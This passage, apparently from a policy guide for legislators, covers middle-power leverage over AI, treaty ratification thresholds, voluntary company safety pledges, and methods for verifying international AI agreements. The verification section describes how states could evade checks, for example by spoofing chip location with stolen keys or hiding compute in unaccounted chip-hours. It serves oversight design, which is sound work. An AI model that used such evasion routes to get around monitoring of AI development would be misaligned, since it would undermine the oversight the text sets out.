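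A smaller market can sometimes be enough to make a company change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. It restored the service about a month later, after adding privacy information and age checks. But those changes were easy to make, and a company might leave a small market rather than delay its next model. A law about sales also has little effect on a model that its developer uses only internally.

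The United States can also retaliate. Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine over a tax on large technology companies, and Canada gave up its own digital tax in 2025 to save trade talks, according to Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two strongest models. Countries that threaten to refuse American models have less leverage if the US government can withhold the best ones.

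#### Chip-making equipment

The most advanced AI chips depend on lithography machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can make. The machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany, and both countries signed the call. This gives them potentially enormous leverage, but it is difficult to use. ASML sells most of these machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt friendly countries first. Installed machines would keep working for some time, although losing ASML's parts and engineers would make them harder to maintain. The machines also contain American components, which gives Washington influence over where ASML can sell them.

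The main suppliers are moving closer to the United States. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the call, have joined Britain, Japan, South Korea and others in an American-led declaration to secure the AI supply chain. Germany and the Netherlands are likely to follow, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. Members could ask for incident reports or testing access in return for their cooperation, which would be more realistic than an embargo on chip equipment.

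#### Data-centre sites

Norway has cheap hydropower, and the United Arab Emirates has money and land for very large data centres. A government that hosts a data centre can inspect it and require its operator to record who uses the chips, which other governments cannot do. But the hosts need American chips, and since November Singapore has needed American licences for advanced ones. Companies can also move new projects to another country, so several countries would have to adopt the same rules at once to stop developers from choosing the most permissive host.

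#### Testing expertise

Britain is the best example of a middle power with something the laboratories want, which is its testing institute. But the institute's early access to American models depends on the American government, which blocked that access for a time and lifted the block only on 11 October, CNA reported. Singapore also has a testing institute, and its digital minister was pleased that OpenAI had mentioned it in an article on safety standards, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*.

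Middle powers could make their testers less dependent on goodwill by making testing a condition of market access. If Britain, Canada and the EU each required an outside test before sale and accepted one another's results, a company would need only one test for all three markets. If the United States then blocked testers' early access to a model, it would delay the company's sales in those markets.

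#### Votes at the United Nations

The call's 20 countries have about a tenth of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. They would need 77 more for a majority if every country voted. No country has a veto there, so a majority could open treaty talks over American and Chinese objections. It could not make either country join the treaty.

The members could start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, as Amodei urged governments to do at the Security Council in September. The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, which released its first thematic brief on the day of the call, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel would be a natural place to propose the thresholds that the call does not specify.

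### Proposals for a coalition

The most ambitious published plan is *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, including ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti. They propose that middle powers restrict dangerous AI research among themselves, monitor one another, and use trade measures against countries that don't join. Each new member would increase the pressure on the remaining countries, until even the United States and China had good reason to join.

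The plan depends on early members acting when the coalition is weakest and retaliation would hurt them most. Canada alone could not keep even a tax on technology companies. The EU would be strong enough to make a difference, but its members set trade policy together. A trade measure normally needs the support of 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. The eight members that signed the call have about 38 percent of the population, so supporters would have to win over at least seven more governments, including some large ones. Winning them over is work for national legislators in countries such as France, Italy and Poland.

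A coalition could begin with a much smaller task, such as keeping a register of serious AI incidents. In October, about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to keep such a register and set containment standards for AI systems with strong hacking skills. They also want developers to keep these systems disconnected from outside networks at first. A few governments could set up the register without waiting for a treaty and invite companies to report to it. The computer scientist Yann LeCun did not sign the call, and has said that the recent incidents were mostly engineering failures. Even if he is right, engineers would learn from a shared record of those failures.

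Some middle powers also want to build frontier AI. In March, the Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore sharing computing capacity and collaborating on frontier models designed for safety, according to a Norwegian government statement (2026). Macron said in June that France would speed up investment to close the gap with the leaders within 6 to 12 months. A government trying to catch up will be reluctant to accept a cap on training, though it could still agree to common safety standards. A coalition should find out early which of its members want restraint and which want to catch up.

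### When would a treaty take effect?

A treaty usually binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. Its drafters choose what counts as enough, and past treaties have used very different rules.

The landmine treaty needed ratification by any 40 states to take effect. It reached that number within a year of opening for signature and took effect in March 1999, without the United States, Russia or China.

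The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals. Countries that used almost none of the chemicals could not bring it into force by themselves. It took effect in January 1989, with the United States among its first members.

The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not, so it is still not in force after 30 years. The rule protects each named state from being bound before its rivals, but it also gives each a veto.

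Drafters could apply the Montreal rule to AI by replacing consumption with computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in its data was in the United States, 15 percent in China, and 10 percent in all other countries combined. The data covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI computing, and construction since then will have changed the shares, but only a large change would affect the results below.

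| Rule | Result if all 20 countries behind the call ratified |
|---|---|
| 40 ratifications | Halfway there |
| 11 ratifications with two thirds of AI computing | Enough countries, but at most about 10% of the computing |
| Every named state, including the United States and China | Blocked until both ratify |

Britain, France, Japan and India would not help much, because their computing is part of the same 10 percent. The United States could satisfy the two-thirds test alone, and with ten small partners it could bring the treaty into force without China. American senators would probably reject a treaty that could take effect that way. To make both countries necessary, the drafters would have to set the required share above 85 percent, the most that the rest of the world could reach without China.

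A share rule also gives bargaining power to any country whose share is needed to reach the threshold. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that produced at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States, with about 36 percent, refused to ratify, the treaty could not reach 55 percent without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

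Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" could learn from the original agency's statute, which needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. This rule ensured that important nuclear countries would take part without letting any one of them block the agency. The statute took effect in July 1957, nine months after governments approved the text. A similar list would be harder to write for AI because only two countries have most of the computing power. Requiring ratification from just one of them would prevent either from blocking the agreement alone, but the country that ratified might have to restrain itself while the other did not.

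Drafters could avoid much of this by letting different duties take effect under different conditions. Incident reporting and shared testing standards could start after 11 ratifications, because they are useful even among a few countries. A cap on training could wait until members had 90 percent of the world's AI computing. The early members would then have a working organisation, and none would be bound by a cap before the United States and China were. A legislature could ratify the whole treaty at the start, so a later change of government would be less likely to delay the cap.

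### Would it restrain anybody?

An obvious objection to a coalition without the United States and China is that its members would have little frontier AI development to restrain. Latvia or Kenya would lose almost nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, so Washington and Beijing would learn very little about what either government would give up. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, and it came into force in 2021 after 50 had ratified it, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined.

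Supporters reply that a group can write terms that larger countries accept later. The Montreal Protocol grew this way. It restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, and in 1990 its members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for phasing out the chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. But the United States, which used more of these chemicals than any other country, supported the protocol from the beginning. An AI coalition of middle powers would have no such member and could withhold little that the countries outside it need.

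OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, so a coalition may be able to influence the laboratories without a treaty with Washington. The companies' promises are voluntary and full of qualifications, but a middle power can make some of them legal requirements for companies that sell in its market. That would do very little to restrain Chinese developers that sell nothing there.

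The nuclear precedent is most relevant to a ban or a cap on training, and a middle-power coalition should not expect to impose either. The coalition has a better chance of influencing practical rules that the United States and China have not yet written. The incident channel between the two countries, for example, still has no public rules. If 20 countries already used a common reporting form when American and Chinese officials discussed such rules, the officials could start from that form instead of inventing one.

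## Checking that a commitment is kept

A common reporting form is of little use if companies leave out their worst incidents. Governments that agree to limit AI therefore need to check that both domestic companies and foreign governments comply. A government can send inspectors to companies at home, demand documents and impose fines, provided its legislature has given it those powers. Foreign governments can refuse to admit inspectors, and one that wants to cheat can use its police and secrecy laws to hide what it is doing.

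### Three promises by companies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set a limit on the risk it would accept from a model. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below that limit. This promise is stronger than most voluntary pledges because keeping it could mean giving up a product. But each company set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model exceeded it. Several missed the deadline for publishing a framework, and nobody could penalise them.

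Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which sets out how the companies would supervise themselves. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, form an internal team to check the monitoring, and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee of its board would receive the reports. The accord lets each company choose its own auditor and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, sets no single testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

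On 3 December the White House task force that oversees the accord agreed deadlines with the companies. The companies are to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force had told laboratories in October to report rogue behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

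A president can punish a company without a new law, for example by cancelling federal contracts, but he can also overlook a breach by a company he likes. Binding rules would have to come from Congress, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) noted about an earlier order. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and a member of Congress who introduces such a bill can quote that sentence to all six companies.

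King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. They came out of talks that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, arranged with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The ten principles are general, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports the foundation as saying they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. Sources disagree on whether anyone signed them. LaCasse lists several companies as signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none formally signed and that the principles require no reporting.

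One passage of the principles could still help legislators. According to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), it acknowledges that red lines on biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and self-replicating AI will require international agreement. An MP could ask each company that helped draft the principles which agreement it would support.

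| Undertaking | Main promise | Who checks | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Set a risk limit and hold back any model that exceeds it | The company, with outsiders if it chooses | Nobody directly |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside audit and board oversight | An auditor the company hires | The president, informally |
| Dumfries House Principles | Ten general principles | Nobody | Nobody |

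Other laws may give these promises some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and investors can sue over false statements that cost them money. Both kinds of lawsuit require a statement specific enough for a court to find it false. A company's claim that it had hired an auditor by 31 December could be specific enough, but a claim that its AI serves people and the environment probably would not be.

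### The letter to Google DeepMind

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company had promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, played in them. The campaign group PauseAI organised the parliamentarians' open letter, and the signers included Lord Browne, the former defence secretary. They objected to the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model. Google made it available on 25 March and opened it to free users within days, but published a short safety document only in mid-April and a fuller one at the end of the month.

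Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by Britain's AI Security Institute. In the spring it had called the release experimental and said the safety documents would follow at the full launch. Time magazine, which first reported the letter, also reported that Google gave the institute access only after the public could use the model.

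A model that anyone can use for free is deployed in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Seoul text does not define deployment or set a deadline for publishing test results. Google could therefore deny a breach, and no regulator or court had authority to decide who was right. The signers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and name the outside testers for each release. Google did not admit a breach and faced no penalty.

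Google published safety documents at the same time as it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. The letter may have contributed, but by then the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply, and California had passed a law requiring developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The Californian law settles the question of timing that Google and the parliamentarians had argued about, and the state's attorney general can seek fines for breaches. British legislators who want the same requirement could copy the clause on timing.

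### How one state can check another

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that inspectors have to confirm that a country is using its declared AI chips as it says it is, and find out whether it has undeclared chips. They describe six largely independent ways to do this, three that rely on technology in or around the chips and three that rely on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a similar set and stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

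| Method | Usable now? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in data centres | Yes, if the country admits inspectors | Undeclared chips, and what the declared ones are computing |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | Older chips, and chips whose secret key someone has stolen |
| Checking declared workloads | Needs years of development | Work on undeclared chips |
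| Intelligence gathering | Yes | Small projects in ordinary-looking buildings |
| Protected whistleblowers | Yes | Projects with few staff, all loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | People who lie well |

#### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, whereas a developer can spread a training run over many ordinary buildings. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none left. They would know how much computing power a site had but not what that power was used for, much like the congressmen who visited the Soviet radar in 1987.

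Servers in known places could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. However, someone who extracted the chip's secret key could use it to send replies from another location. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who had organised the letter to Iran, introduced a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Legislators who distrust agreements may therefore still support tools that a later agreement would need.

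Inspectors would start with an incomplete count of AI chips because some have been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

#### Checking what the chips do

A data centre could log its work and let inspectors rerun samples of it to see whether they got the same results. The inspectors would need computers that both countries trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Sensors could also measure how much power the chips used, to check that the logged work accounted for all of it.

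The unexplained remainder can be dangerous even when it is small. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them. At 40 percent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The other 5 percent could therefore perform

360,000 × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 5 × 10²³ operations a month.

In two months, that would add up to 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft superintelligence treaty forbids training. A site ten times as large would reach that level in about six days, so inspectors at large sites would have to account for nearly all of the computing done there.

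Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that may be ready sooner. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limit data flow between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

#### Relying on people

Whistleblowers, interviews and spies need no new technology, so an agreement signed soon would depend heavily on them. A secret project with many employees is risky for the state that runs it. If 200 people work on one and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

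1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent.

With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports a breach is only 18 percent. The real chance would be lower, because a government can also choose loyal staff and threaten their families. Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without the other country's permission, but they may be unable to prove one to allies or legislators without exposing their sources.

#### How much confidence is possible today

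Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. They also warn that verification can leak secrets and concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic. They think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, but only with strong political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries.

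These methods could work better for a cap on training in the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, than for a cap low enough to cover a site with 10,000 chips. Even a perfect check would show only that a country had obeyed the rule, and the rule might be out of date by then.

### Why banned research is harder to find

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether anyone could enforce the draft treaty's ban on some research. Aaron Scher, who earlier helped write the treaty, cites a study of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those advances needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in under four days. The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 of these chips without monitoring, so researchers could do much of the banned work on permitted equipment.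 Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size worldwide.

Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make them easier for inspectors to detect. Perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and a criminal ban would scare away most of them and their investors. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. But AI systems that do the research themselves would make detection harder, because anyone can copy them.

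Scher lists 28 measures. At organisations that declare themselves, full-time auditors could work on site, AI tools could screen code for forbidden experiments, and researchers could register their plans in advance. He ranks whistleblowers first among the measures against secret projects, followed by intelligence gathering. He also includes lie detectors, although scientists have not established that they are reliable.

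Civil libertarians would have good reason to resist many of these measures. A legislator who shares their objections could support a cap on training but not a ban on research, provided the law required frequent reviews of the cap's threshold.

### What a legislature can supply

#### Inspection powers

Even when an agreement provides for inspections, inspectors will usually need a domestic law to enter a private data centre against its owner's wishes. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 gave international inspectors such access to chemical sites. Under the treaty that the act implements, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member cannot refuse, though Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. In its 1998 law implementing the treaty, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national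 security. An AI law with the same exception would encourage China to refuse inspections on the same grounds.

Legislators can create domestic inspection powers before any treaty exists. American nuclear regulators have stationed inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and a statute could similarly station AI inspectors at the largest AI laboratories. American negotiators would then know from experience what inspectors need to see and what laboratories can safely keep secret.

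#### Whistleblowers

Employees who report a breach risk losing their careers and shares, and possibly being sued. A law should protect them when they report to a named official body, even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill with sponsors from both parties to protect AI workers who report dangers. British ministers could by order add the AI Security Institute to the list of bodies that employees may approach with legal protection. Some governments have already promised confidential channels in the Paris Declaration, so their legislators can ask how employees can reach them.

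Paying whistleblowers also helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI would need a law with fines, because a voluntary accord produces no penalties to share. Scher suggests offering asylum to people who report on a foreign government's project, and to their families.

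#### Budgets

What legislatures fund now will partly determine what negotiators can offer later. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of a secure device that checks a chip's work within two years, then fit it to existing chips. Testing institutes could run trials with willing companies and pay outside teams to try to defeat each device. The institutes also need money for their own computers and specialists, so that they do not depend on the companies they test.

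#### Regular reports

The State Department must already report to Congress every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements, and Congress could add AI agreements to that report. Congress also has an underused way to obtain agreements that are not legally binding. Since 2023, the executive has had to send it some of these. A letter to the secretary of state from the chair or senior opposition member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee extends this duty to the agreement it discusses, with exceptions for some military and intelligence arrangements. One letter might be enough to obtain whatever the United States and China have written down about their incident channel.

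#### A committee that can see secrets

Much of the evidence about another country's compliance will be secret, so some legislators need a right to see it. The intelligence committees of the US Congress have that right, and agencies must keep them informed of significant activities. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine members from both Houses, oversees the main intelligence agencies. The AI Security Institute is part of an ordinary department, so the committee may have no clear right to examine its secret work. The committee has complained about similar gaps elsewhere in government. It and the prime minister could close this gap without a new Act, by amending the written agreement that sets the committee's remit.

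Such a committee would have to judge ambiguous evidence. Suppose 2 percent of inspected sites are breaking the rules, and inspections catch 80 percent of those but wrongly flag 5 percent of the rest. Inspecting 1,000 sites would then flag 16 violators and 49 innocent sites, so about three in four flagged sites would be innocent. An agreement should therefore require a quick second inspection before anyone can use a flagged site as a reason to leave, and the committee should see both results. Its members could not publish what they learned, but they could tell colleagues whether they agreed with the minister's conclusion.

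### Questions for a minister

British MPs may soon have an agreement to examine. Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global one in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Ministers can still change a text while they are negotiating it, so members should start asking these questions early:

- Is the agreement legally binding, and will this legislature vote on it?
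- Which companies and governments have signed? Where can members read the list?
- What must each of them do that it does not do today, and by what date?
- Does the agreement cover training and internal use, or only models on public release?
- Who does the checking, who pays them, and who receives their findings?
- If another country cheated, how long would it take to find out, and how far ahead could it get in that time?
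- Who decides that a breach has happened, and what follows?
- What new laws and money does the agreement need? When will the government introduce them?
- Which committee will see the secret evidence?
- What evidence would justify ending the limits?

A minister who cannot answer all of them in the first week may still have a good agreement. Some answers, however, suggest that a commitment is empty:

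- The main duties begin with "aim to", "explore" or "where appropriate".
- Governments or companies disagree about who signed.
- Every signatory already complied on the day it signed.
- The company chooses its own auditor, and nobody outside sees the report.
- The minister describes a breach as unthinkable and has no procedure for one.
- A deadline has passed, and no official can say who met it.
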